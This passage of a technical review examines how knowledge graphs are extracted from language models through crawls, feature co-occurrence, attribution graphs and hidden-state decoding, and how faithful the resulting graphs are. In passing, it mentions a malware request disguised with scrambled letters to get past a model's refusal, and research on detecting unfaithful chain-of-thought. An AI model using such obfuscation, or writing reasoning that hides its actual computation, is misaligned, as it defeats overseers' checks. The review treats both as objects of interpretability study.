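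Extraction was least repeatable for obscure entities. Giordano and Razniewski measured an entity's popularity by its number of Wikidata statements. The overlap was 0.51 for the most popular quarter of entities and 0.22 for entities missing from Wikidata. This is a drawback for an auditor, who can check well-known subjects in other ways and would use an extracted graph mainly to find things nobody had listed.

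### Changing the seed, the language and the model

| What changed between the Babylon runs | Variation in yield | Overlap | Semantic match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| Seed | 0.10 | 0.33 | 57.9% |
| Temperature of 1 instead of 0 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 57.2% |
| Model (only those whose crawls ended) | 0.43 | 0.27 | 49.7% |
| Language of the prompt | 0.90 | 0.01 | 21.8% |

Rerunning the same crawl replaces about half of the entities, and changing the seed or temperature does no more harm than that. These figures support a narrower claim than Giordano and Razniewski make when they call the method highly robust to such changes.

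Language made the largest difference. The number of entities ranged from 412 with a Turkish prompt to 11,759 with an Italian one, though the Italian crawl was one of the three that did not end on their own. Names in different languages rarely match letter for letter, so an overlap near zero is weak evidence that the graphs differ in content. Machine translation into English raised the overlap only to 0.06 and the semantic match to 28.1%, but it also added errors. GPT-4.1-mini may have stored different things about Babylon in different languages, or it may have stored the same things and produce different parts of them. Either way, a graph from English prompts describes what the model produces in English.

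The comparison between models excludes the three whose crawls did not end. For the other three, the semantic match was 49.7%, less than nine points below the figure for reruns of GPT-4.1-mini, so two lists of Babylonian entities from that model resemble each other only somewhat more than lists from different models do. Each model had two runs, so the average may include some pairs from the same model, which would make the models look more alike than they are. Models that learned from similar texts will name many of the same kings and gods, but an auditor who wants to attribute an entry to a particular model first needs to know how much that model's own runs differ.

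This control is missing from a much larger comparison. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B write encyclopedia articles from memory, following the links in each article to find the next subjects. All three started from Vannevar Bush, and each contributed 120,000 articles to the comparison. The subjects that appeared in all three collections made up only 7.3% of all subjects and about 17% of each collection. Saeed and Razniewski attribute this to differences in what the models know. They rule out chance by citing the finding that a new seed changes no more than a rerun does, but in that finding the rerun changed about half of the entities. The crawls also stopped at a fixed size, so which subjects were included depended on the order in which a model mentioned them. Running the same model twice at this size would show how much of the difference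 comes from differences between the models.

### Keeping what several runs share

Giordano and Razniewski recommend repeating a crawl and keeping only what the runs have in common. They divided nine of the Babylon runs into groups of three and kept the entities that appeared in all three runs of a group. The three resulting lists were more alike than single runs, with a semantic match of 75% instead of 58.3%. But each list took three runs to produce and had around 60% fewer entities than a single run (689, 564 and 671, compared with about 1,670).

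The released graphs follow a more lenient rule, keeping every triple that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. For Babylon this leaves 12,738 triples, slightly more than the 11,671 in an average run. The threshold is three because the number of surviving triples falls steeply as the threshold rises to three and more slowly after that. This is a reasonable way to pick a cut-off, but it has no connection to the knowledge stored in GPT-4.1-mini.

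Both rules treat rarity as a sign of noise, which makes sense for random errors. But a triple can also be rare because few runs reached its subject. The Celestial Bull turned up in only two of the ten runs, and both rules would delete its seven triples even though they were identical each time. It would be better to count how often a triple appears among the runs that asked about its subject. If too few runs asked, the program can ask again, which takes far less work than another crawl.

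### Is 94.5% better than 75%?

The reported accuracy of GPTKB 2.0 (from GPT-5.1) is much higher than that of GPTKB v1.5 (from GPT-4.1), but the figures cannot be compared directly because the two accuracy checks differed in many ways.

For v1.5, Ghosh and colleagues sampled 100 triples from each layer of the crawl. They entered each triple's subject and object into a search engine and gave the first five snippets to Llama 3.1 70B, which judged 75% of the triples true, 5.5% plausible and 19.5% false. The share of true triples hardly changed with distance from the seed, even though entities further out were less likely to be in Wikidata.

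Hu and colleagues checked 200 triples from GPTKB 2.0 by hand and found 94.5% true. A language model that could write its own search queries judged 1,000 triples and found 92.8% true. In both checks, the judge saw the description of the subject that GPT-5.1 had written during the crawl. Without the description, the language model's figure fell to 80.0%. Hu and colleagues also tried three other judges on triples without descriptions.

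| Graph | Judge | Saw a description? | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.5 | Llama 3.1 70B, fixed search | no | 75% | 19.5% |
| 2.0 | person | yes | 94.5% | 2.0% |
| 2.0 | model writing its own searches | yes | 92.8% | 0.5% |
| 2.0 | model without the description | no | 80.0% | 7.7% |
| 2.0 | Llama 4 Scout, fixed search | no | 79.9% | 19.9% |
| 2.0 | Opus 4.7, own searches | no | 76.2% | 1.7% |
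| 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, own searches | no | 83.9% | 1.4% |

The Llama 4 Scout check of GPTKB 2.0 most resembles the earlier check. When these two are compared, the gain in true triples shrinks from nearly 20 points to about five, and the share of false triples is practically the same in both graphs. The comparison is still imperfect because the checks used different Llama models and different samples.

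Two explanations fit the drop from 92.8% to 80.0%. A bare triple about John Martin does not show which John Martin it concerns, so a judge may look up the wrong man and reject a true statement. It is also possible that the description, which a language model wrote, makes the judge more likely to accept the triple that follows, a risk that Hu and colleagues acknowledge. People have trouble with bare triples too. In an earlier trial without descriptions, a manual check found 83.5% of GPT-5.1's triples true. When a second author rejudged 100 of the 200 triples, the two human judges agreed on 90.

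The number of false triples is the least certain figure. Judges rated between 0.5% and 19.9% of the triples in GPTKB 2.0 false, which is about 190,000 to 7.6 million triples. Much of the spread comes from how judges treat statements they cannot confirm. Opus 4.7 labeled 19.2% of them plausible, while Llama 4 Scout never used that label. A fair comparison of the two graphs would have one judge assess triples from both, on the same subjects and with the same evidence.

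### Wrong merges and wrong splits

Hu and colleagues also checked by hand how well the software for GPTKB 2.0 had decided which names refer to the same thing. A wrong merge puts two different things under one entry, and a wrong split gives one thing two entries.

| | Wrong merges | Wrong splits |
|---|---|---|
| Entities with the same name | 2% | 0% |
| Entities with different names | 9% | 5% |
| Relations | 11% | 9% |
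| Classes | 13% | 6% |

The 5% is probably too low because the search for duplicates covered only the 20 entries with the most similar names. These rates also come from samples of merging decisions, so they are not the share of all triples that contain such an error.

One wrong merge changed a triple about MATE Settings Daemon, a Linux program. In the original triple, the program uses GSettings, an interface for reading and saving settings. The software merged GSettings into dconf, the storage system that usually sits behind that interface. The new triple may well be true, so a check against the web could pass it even though GPT-5.1 had named GSettings.

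In v1.5, merging sometimes changed the meaning of a relation. Ghosh and colleagues checked randomly chosen triples until they had 50 they could not verify. In 32 of these the object was wrong, usually something related to the right answer. Nine had a subject that was obscure, ambiguous or non-existent. The other nine had an odd relation, probably because the software had merged two relations with different meanings. For instance, the television series *Connections* has the "method" tt0078588, which is its identifier in the film database IMDb. If GPT-4.1 originally gave that string as an identifier, its answer was correct and merging introduced the error. Merging may therefore account for nearly a fifth of the apparent falsehoods.

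### The missing spouses

Some missing triples can be found without outside evidence. Marriage is symmetric, so a graph that lists Ben as Anna's spouse should also list Anna as Ben's. Ghosh and colleagues found that only 16% of the spouse triples in v1.5 have this converse. Of the 20 common symmetric relations they examined, sibling was the most complete, at 23%.

The converse could be missing because of how the model was questioned. It may never have been asked about Ben, or he may be in the graph under another name. If he is obscure, the prompt suggested only five or ten facts, which may not have included his marriage. To test this, Ghosh and colleagues took 100 spouse triples without a converse and asked GPT-4.1 for the missing statement. It gave the expected name in 9% of the cases and returned nothing in 13%. In the rest it made up an answer.

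If the converses were missing mainly because of incomplete questioning, a direct request should have recovered far more of them. The result therefore suggests a gap in the model but doesn't prove one. Some of the original triples were probably false, so they had no true converse to recover. People also remarry and share names, and v1.5 identifies them by name alone. A single request in one wording is also a weak test of what a model can produce.

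Ghosh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 "cannot judge relation symmetry", but a known weakness of language models suggests a different explanation. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to answer when asked about B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives a stricter definition, under which a model trained on the fact A R B has the curse if it cannot produce A when given B and R⁻¹, the inverse of the relation R. Swapping A and B alone is not always a valid test, because the relation may have to change too. The inverse of "husband of" is "wife of" in a marriage between a man and a woman, while "spouse of" is its own inverse.

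A model with this weakness may still have learned that marriage is mutual. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments that separate whether a model has learned inverse relations from the order in which it saw the names. The order caused the failures. Most models generate text from left to right, and they learn to predict the second name from the first but not the first from the second. When training included both orders, accuracy became almost equal in the two directions.

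The reversal curse now looks less like an inherent limit of models that write from left to right than earlier research often suggested. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversal tasks from near zero to 50% by changing the data used for further training. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill gaps anywhere in a text, are also less affected. The weakness can therefore be reduced, but it is still present in ordinary training.

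It may explain the missing spouses in GPTKB, but this is uncertain because GPT-4.1's training data are not public. It would fit couples in which only one partner is famous, since most texts would then start from the famous partner. In that case, whether the model holds a triple depends on which name comes first. A program could easily add all the converses, which would make the graph more complete and more useful for looking up facts. But the graph would then be a less accurate description of GPT-4.1, because it would contain triples that the model failed to produce in most of the tested cases.

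### Silence and error

To study statements that nobody can confirm, Saeed and Razniewski split a sample of their encyclopedia articles into single claims. They retrieved evidence using only the subject's name, so that an article's text could not affect its own check, and had GPT-4.1-nano compare the claims with the evidence. In a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and neither supported nor contradicted 30.5%. The share of unverifiable claims was 4% one step from the seed and 43% six steps away, while the share of contradicted claims stayed at 2% or less throughout.

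In *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a companion paper about the project's website, they sum this up by calling the model's dominant failure "silence, not error". The wording is misleading, since GPT-5-mini did make these claims and the evidence neither confirmed nor contradicted them. An unverifiable claim may be correct knowledge about an obscure subject or an invention that no web page contradicts. They concede that the evidence cannot distinguish the two, so the 1.2% counts only the errors that their sources could expose.

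To measure what a model omits, one has to start from known facts and count how many are missing from its output. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) tested 20 models this way, using the GPTKB prompt and a sample of 500 subjects from Wikipedia. The reference statements for each subject came from Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, produced 26.4% of the reference statements, and the references supported 67.1% of what it produced. GPT-5 Nano reached 82.7% support but produced only 8.9% of the reference statements. No model produced more than 35% of them, and asking for more triples only slightly changed the balance between coverage and support.

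Models therefore very often omit facts when they answer an open request. However, the figures compare the answers with the web, so a missing fact may be one the model never learned or one it learned but left out. Asking the model about that particular fact could help to tell which.

### Where both measures fall short of fidelity

An extracted graph can pass checks of both repeatability and accuracy and still misdescribe the model. At temperature zero a model mostly picks its likeliest continuation, so it can repeat a guess as consistently as something it has learned. Suppose all ten crawls contain (Harbour Clinic, director, Anna Weiss). The model may have learned this, or it may have nothing stored about the clinic and produce the same likely-sounding name each time. If someone called Anna Weiss happens to run the clinic, the guess is also accurate. The score for always guessing the most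 common object on LAMA showed that lucky guesses are not negligible for common answers.

The software that assembles the graph can be just as consistent. If it merged GSettings into dconf on every run, the resulting triple would be repeatable and perhaps true, even though GPT-5.1 never generated it.

Failing the checks also proves little. A fact that the model outputs whenever it is prompted for it may be missing from most runs because the crawl seldom reaches its subject, as with the Celestial Bull. A false triple may also match exactly what the model has stored.

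Checking whether a triple is faithful requires going back to the model. Researchers can first compare the triple with the model's raw answer, which reveals errors made in assembling the graph. They can then vary the question, because an answer that appears under only one prompt may come more from the prompt than from anything the model has stored. Calling the triple a belief would require further tests beyond repeating the crawl.

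## Building a graph from the model's internal activations

Besides questioning a model again, a researcher can record its activations and build a graph from them. This method has no elicitation prompt to influence how many facts the model states, but an edge in such a graph seldom means the same thing as an edge in GPTKB.

An edge may record that two features (directions in the activations that respond to recognisable concepts) are active in the same sentences, or that one feature contributed to another while the model processed a particular text. It may also be a statement decoded from a hidden state, which is the list of activations at one layer and one position in the text.

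| Meaning of an edge from A to B | The edge is wrong if | A way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are active together | the counts are wrong | count again |
| A contributes to B on this text | changing A leaves B as it was | suppress A and measure what follows |
| A hidden state carries the statement "A relation B" | the statement came from somewhere else | repeat the decoding with an unrelated hidden state |

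### Choosing features with the help of other textbooks

Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, built graphs of the first two kinds from the activations of one of Google's open Gemma 2 models as it processed the textbook *Concepts of Biology*. They used ready-made sparse autoencoders for layers 20 and 21, each with about 65,000 features. Many of those features respond to punctuation, formatting or phrases that any textbook uses, so they first filtered the features.

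They also ran the model on *Modern World History* and *Physical Geology*. After removing features that were hardly active in the biology book, they ranked the rest mainly by how much more active each feature was in that book than in the other two, and how strongly it was concentrated in particular parts of the biology book. They then used an automated judge to check the top 30,000. For each feature, they gave the judge a description, example sentences from all three books, and the titles of the relevant chapters. They used it to check whether the concept was visible in the sentences, belonged to biology, and fitted biology better than it fitted the other books.

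This filter removes much of the clutter, but it also limits what the graph can reveal. A feature for fossils may score poorly because geologists write about fossils too. If the model links a biological concept to something unrelated to biology, the filter removes the unrelated concept and the link is lost. An openly extracted graph is valuable partly because it can contain things nobody thought of, and a strict filter removes some of them.

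### What a weight of 0.4 means

The program counts a feature as present in a sentence if its activation on any token exceeds a threshold, which the program sets from that feature's range of activations. The weight of the edge between features A and B is their Jaccard overlap, the measure Giordano and Razniewski used to compare two crawls. Here it is the number of sentences with both features divided by the number with at least one. Suppose A responds to breathing and is present in 40 sentences, B responds to oxygen and is present in 30, and both are present in 20. The weight is then 20 / (40 + 30 − 20) = 0.4. The program keeps only the strongest edges of each feature.

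The weight does not measure causation. Two models can have the same weight of 0.4 between A and B but behave differently when A is switched off. In one, B disappears from the 20 shared sentences because A was driving it. In the other, B stays active in all 30 because it responds directly to the word "oxygen". The weight also has no direction, since it is the same from A to B as from B to A. A feature that always suppresses another would never share a sentence with it, so the pair would get a weight of zero despite a strong causal link.

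The weight does not show whether two features occur together more often than they would by chance. In a book of 1,000 sentences, two unrelated features that appear in 40 and 30 sentences would share 40 × 30 / 1,000 = 1.2 sentences on average, so 20 is far more than expected. In a text of 50 sentences they would share 24, so 20 is slightly fewer than expected. The formula gives 0.4 in both cases because it ignores sentences in which neither feature is present.

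Winnicki and colleagues also build graphs for paragraphs, subchapters and chapters, counting a feature as present in the whole unit if it is active in at least one sentence. Two features can therefore co-occur in a chapter even if they are never active within ten pages of each other.

### Recovering the chapters

The co-occurrence graph reflects the organisation of the textbook, which is the main evidence for it. In the sentence graph, 87% of the total edge weight connects features that belong mainly to the same chapter. The figure is 81% in the paragraph graph, 57.5% in the subchapter graph and 23% in the chapter graph. Features from the same chapter are also closer together in the sentence graph than features from different chapters, but only by about 17% on average. On a map of the graph, the chapters on inheritance and on the respiratory system occupy different regions, and the subchapters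 on respiration have distinguishable centres within the respiratory region.

Winnicki and colleagues call this an external test because the program did not use chapter labels to arrange or cluster the graph, but they acknowledge that the filtering used chapter statistics. That weakens the test considerably, because a feature active in only one chapter can share sentences only with other features active in that chapter. A filter that favours such features before the edges are drawn therefore raises the 87%.

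Even a filter that used no information about chapters would not remove the influence of the book's text. Sentences about lungs often mention oxygen, so any system that responds to both words will connect them, however it organises biology internally. A graph of the words alone, built without a language model, might also recover the chapters. The useful measurement would be how much better the features recover the chapters than the words do.

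Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) made a similar comparison on a different task in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, a study of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019. They turned each of 2,048 features into a graph of the tokens that occur near its strong activations, and grouped features with similar graphs. They then measured how well the groups separated features by type of token, such as letters, digits or symbols. The graphs scored 0.760 and plain token counts scored 0.854. The test favours the counts, since the types came from the same lists of frequent tokens. Even so, it shows that simple word statistics can reproduce much of a result that appears structural. The researchers do not claim to explain what the features do inside GPT-2.

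### Paths from layer 20 to layer 21

Winnicki and colleagues add a transcoder to get directed edges. A transcoder takes activations at one point in the model and predicts what the model computes from them, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained to reproduce the activations it receives. Their transcoder has about 16,000 units between layers 20 and 21. Each unit responds to one direction in the activations at layer 20 and adds another direction at layer 21.

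For a source feature a, a unit k and a target feature b, the program computes on each token

evidence = on(a) × read(a, k) × activity(k) × write(k, b) × on(b)

Here on(a) and on(b) are each 1 if that feature is active and 0 if not. The read term measures how well a's direction matches the direction unit k responds to, and the write term measures how far the unit's output points towards b. With a read term of 0.5, an activity of 2 and a write term of 0.3, the evidence is 0.3 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. The weight of the edge is the sum of this evidence over all units and all tokens in a sentence.

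Unlike co-occurrence, such an edge requires a possible route from a to b, but it does not measure a's effect on b. The formula ignores how active a is, so a feature that barely passes its threshold counts as much as a dominant one, and other features may have activated the unit. It also sets negative matches to zero, so inhibition never appears in the graph. Winnicki and colleagues say that an edge is not a claim about unique causal structure in the model. They did not switch features off to see what changed, and they say the most important extension would be edges based on attribution, which calculates contributions directly.

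A single sentence can activate thousands of features, so the program also groups them. It sorts the features into a tree by how similar their written descriptions are and gives each branch a heading. It can then draw a whole branch as one node, unless a recorded edge connects two features in that branch, since merging them would hide the edge. Two features with similar descriptions can end up in one node even if the model uses them differently.

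### Labels as a source of error

The last step labels each edge with a phrase, so the result looks like an ordinary knowledge graph. For a co-occurrence edge, the labelling program reads sentences with both features present and sentences with only one. One edge joined a feature described as "yellow" to one for national parks. The shared sentences were mostly about Yellowstone, so the edge concerned a place name, not the colour. For a directed edge, the program reads the sentences with the strongest evidence for that path. It rejects phrases that are too general or merely repeat the features' names, and uses a cautious default if the evidence is weak.

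These precautions help, but the sentences come from the textbook. If the program labels the edge between haemoglobin and oxygen "carries", the label may summarise the book well, but it doesn't establish that Gemma represents that relation. The activations have shown only that two features were active or that a path existed between them. A reader could easily take (haemoglobin, carries, oxygen) for something the model has stored. The risk grows because the programs use one another's output. The descriptions of features shape the filter and the groups, so a wrong description can affect every later step. Winnicki and colleagues give examples of edge labels but no error rate.

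People make similar mistakes when they label features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied features that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition, where they could check every feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. From example texts alone, they had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Such an error would be much harder to notice for a concept such as respiration, which has no complete list of cases to check. They also found that labels are often too broad. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve, although many looked like features for producing that word.

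Winnicki and colleagues present the graphs in their abstract as a way to audit whether a model's reasoning is faithful. In the discussion, they express only the hope that graphs built from activations will prove more faithful than the reasoning a model writes out. They did not compare the two and do not claim to have shown this.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features contributed to one output on one prompt. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model by substituting a cross-layer transcoder for the MLPs. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research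 model had 10 million features. The resulting replacement model produced the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded cases that were easy for the original.

Half is not enough to explain a particular answer, so they build a local replacement model for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run and, at every layer and position, add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. These corrections, called error nodes, feed into other nodes but have no inputs themselves, and nobody can interpret them. With the corrections in place, the output matches the original exactly. That match is built in, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

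The weight of an edge is the activity of its source multiplied by a fixed connection strength, so a feature with activity 2 contributes 0.6 through a connection of strength 0.3. A feature's total input is the sum of the contributions it receives. Attribution edges can have negative weights, unlike the edges in the two graphs from the biology textbook.

In one example, given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model assigns "basketball" a probability of 65%. One path in the graph starts at "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of basketball, football and other sports. Another starts at Jordan's name and raises the score of basketball but lowers that of football. In an extracted graph like GPTKB, this fact is a single edge, (Michael Jordan, plays, basketball), whereas here the answer comes from several paths, some of which don't involve Jordan.

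Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, the program estimates how much each node influences the output along all paths. It keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of this influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For one prompt about an acronym, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes and the usual 80% left 55. An edge missing from the published graph may therefore have existed but been too weak to keep.

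### Checking an edge by suppressing its source

Because an attribution graph describes the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues test it on the original model. They change a feature's activity, usually to the negative of its normal value, and measure the effect on later features and the output. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98 and left the size paths mostly intact. Since 9 + 9 ends in 8, this suggested that Haiku was now using the 9 twice. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 this explanation predicts, so the result of a single intervention can be misleading.

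Some of these tests can hardly fail. A direct edge from A to B already expresses the linear effect of A's output on B's input, so suppressing A with attention frozen almost automatically lowers B. Ameisen and colleagues describe such edges as "nearly forced to be confirmed". Testing effects further along the graph is more informative. If the graph has A raising B, B raising C, and C making the word "basketball" more likely, a researcher can suppress A and check whether C falls and the word becomes less likely.

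They also measured agreement over whole graphs by suppressing every feature in turn on 20 prompts and comparing the effects on later features with the influence that the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good but leaves many wrong predictions about individual pairs of features. In a separate test, they made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the differences grew from layer to layer. A path that spans many layers therefore needs its own test more than a short one does.

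The successful case studies also tested the method somewhat leniently. They usually suppressed several related features at once, tried different ranges of layers, and used the range with the largest effect. Such tests can confirm a rough account of the mechanism, but they don't check the separate prediction that each edge in the graph represents.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Error nodes are the most visible gap. For a representative prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80, so about a fifth of the input to the important nodes came from error nodes. The replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt, was 0.61. Transcoders that write to only one layer scored 0.78 on completeness but only 0.37 on replacement. The gap can be much larger on unusual text. When a user disguised a request for malware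 with scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led Haiku to refuse.

Because attention is frozen, the graph also does not explain how the model selects information through attention. Asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)", which is active on the correct answer. It does not explain how Haiku selected 1945, which is the step that matters for studying stored facts, because that happened through attention.

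The graph also normally leaves out inactive features, even when they are needed to explain an answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku invents an answer about somebody, a researcher needs to know what suppressed these features. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and the made-up Michael Batkin.

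Cross-layer features can also make a computation look simpler than it is. When the model is prompted for the country that Copenhagen is in, a graph from single-layer transcoders contains a chain of features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforce one another. The cross-layer graph reduces this chain to features in the first layer. If the original model contains the chain, the cross-layer graph is less faithful to it.

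Combining the graphs from many prompts into a general map of the model is difficult. The transcoder has connection strengths that are the same for every prompt, but many of the strong connections mean little. Even among those with the largest positive strengths, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Weighting the connections by how often their features are active together removes many of these, but co-occurrence then again affects which connections look important.

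### Tools and later work

Training the transcoder takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model with two billion parameters and about 3,800 hours for one with nine billion. Others can reuse a trained transcoder. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the method for open models and described its graphs as only partly revealing the steps behind an output. The library, *circuit-tracer*, draws the graphs and lets users change features to test them. Neuronpedia hosts a browser for the graphs and presents replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for cross-layer transcoders and cites a first attempt to trace attention through features too.

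The 2026 studies cover more models but still have practical limits. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) produces a graph for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 in a minute or two, but follows only the 7,500 most influential features. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses graphs from Gemma-2-2B to infer whether generated code is correct, allows at most 8,192 features and skips prompts longer than 550 characters. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to a Gemma model that also accepts images, human experts still work out the final mechanism from each graph.

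Transcoders, which are part of this design, have also worked well in an image model. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares them with sparse autoencoders in FLUX.1, which generates images. Transcoders let a researcher calculate how much one feature contributes to another through an MLP, which sparse autoencoders do not. In all six places tested, transcoders were also about as accurate as sparse autoencoders with the same number of active features, or slightly more accurate.

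*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds small attribution graphs for sentences of a model's written reasoning, to find where the text diverges from the computation. It describes the graphs' edges as causal contributions, but they are causal within the replacement model and not necessarily within the original. A mismatch between graph and text could therefore come from misleading reasoning or from an unfaithful graph, and only tests on the original model can show which.

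### Decoding statements from hidden states

Neither co-occurrence nor attribution produces a statement such as (Hamlet, author, William Shakespeare) by itself. An earlier line of work tried to obtain statements directly. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling LLMs*, asked Llama 2, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, to judge 1,400 claims and list the facts behind each judgement. They then tried to find out which facts the model represented at each layer:

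1. Run Llama 2 on a claim, such as "Charlemagne was crowned emperor on Christmas Day", and save the hidden states.
2. At one layer, add together the hidden states at the final tokens of the claim's nouns and verbs.
3. Start a second run with a new prompt that contains a placeholder, the letter x, and replace the placeholder's representation with this sum.
4. Let the second run write a verdict and a list of facts, such as IsDate(Christmas Day, December 25).
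5. Turn the facts into triples and repeat the procedure for every layer.

The result is a series of graphs, one per layer, in which facts appear and disappear. Bronzini and colleagues interpret the series as showing how the model's factual knowledge develops while it processes the claim. In the middle layers, for example, facts related to the claim replace statements about individual words.

The verdicts raise doubts about this interpretation. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims, the second run agreed with the first in 54% of layers when the first verdict was "true", but in only 14% when it was "false". A second prompt biased towards "true" regardless of its input would produce the same pattern. The first run also judged only 58.1% of the FEVER claims correctly, whereas always answering "true" would have scored 72.6%.

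### What the second prompt adds

The second run is a complete run of the language model, so it can add facts from the model's weights that the hidden state did not contain. For example, if the hidden state contains only the idea of Christmas Day, the second run can add the date, and the graph will then show the date at a layer where it was not present. Since both runs used Llama 2, the triple is still evidence that Llama 2 can produce the fact, but it is poor evidence that the fact was in that hidden state or that the model used it to judge the claim.

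Part of the graph's structure also comes from the wording and format of the prompt, as in the GPTKB crawls. The second prompt had its own instruction and three worked examples, two more than the first, so it called for a verdict and supporting facts even if the hidden state contained neither. When Bronzini and colleagues asked for simple triples in early trials, they got more isolated facts, mostly about the subject, so they switched to logical predicates and converted them to triples afterwards.

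*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines this kind of decoding more generally. It distinguishes the target model, which supplies the hidden state, from the verbaliser, which puts it into words. Some methods use one model for both and need no extra training. Others train the verbaliser to answer questions about hidden states. A typical question is "What is the name of the city?", which already reveals that there is a city. If the verbaliser is a different model, or has had further training, a decoded fact may not come from the target model.

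Researchers can detect much of this with controls. They can substitute the hidden state of an unrelated sentence, or give the verbaliser the original text without a hidden state. If the verbaliser still outputs "Anna Weiss" when prompted for the Harbour Clinic's director, the name cannot count as information from the hidden state, and the edge should not enter the graph as a decoded statement.

### Reading out words without a prompt

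*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, avoids the second prompt altogether. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a hidden state would tend to make the model produce, now or later in the text. For each layer, a program measures how small changes there affect the final layer, and averages the effects over many positions and 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J. For a hidden state h, the score of every token in the vocabulary is

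softmax(W · norm(J h))

where norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own table for turning final activations into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the instruction to count to five and introspect deeply, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared neither in the prompt nor in the answer.

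Because the method uses no instruction or worked example, there is much less opportunity to add content. However, because of the averaging, the list reflects what such a hidden state tends to lead to across many contexts, which may differ from its role in this one. The basic method also finds only concepts that are single tokens, so a full name such as Anna Weiss would not appear as one item. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise.

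This method cannot put most of a model's features into words. When those it can are suppressed, the model can still write fluently and interpret its input, although it struggles with more complex reasoning. Decoders that extract a graph from hidden states by making a model write probably miss many of the same features. If a decoded graph lacks a triple, the model may still be using that information in a form that is hard to put into words.

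A list of words also has no edges. If "Hamlet", "Shakespeare" and "Poe" all rank highly, the list does not show who wrote the play. A hidden state representing that Poe did not write it could produce the same three words. To recover the relation, a researcher has to ask the model again or test how it behaves when one of the words changes.

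## Testing whether an extracted statement is a belief of the model

Suppose a crawl yields (Harbour Clinic, director, Anna Weiss), and the raw answer confirms that the model gave Weiss as the director. The triple then records the model's output for one prompt. Calling it a belief implies that the model would also rely on the same statement in other conversations and in tasks unrelated to the crawl. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can have beliefs at all, and their accounts interpret an edge in an extracted graph differently.

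### Can a language model have beliefs?

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, distinguishes the bare model, meaning the network and its trained weights, from the system around it, such as a chatbot. The bare model only predicts how a text is likely to continue. He argues that knowing that "Burundi" often follows "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. For example, a person can know that "little" comes after "Twinkle, twinkle" when there is no further fact to know. Shanahan accepts that a model stores knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does, which doesn't involve believing it.

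Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether a whole system has beliefs. In his view, a simple question-answering program still has none, because it cannot check its sentences against the world or against what other speakers say. This part of the argument is less decisive than it was in 2022, because many chatbots can now search the web and run programs. But a crawl for parametric knowledge queries the model without such tools, so on his view the resulting edges are stored information, like encyclopedia entries, and don't show what the model takes to be true.

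In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) grant that a model's internal states represent the world and ask whether any of these states are beliefs. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas somebody who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant has not made a mistake. A base model has learned only to predict text, so an internal state that represents the world wrongly is not defective if it improves the predictions. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that base models generally have no beliefs.

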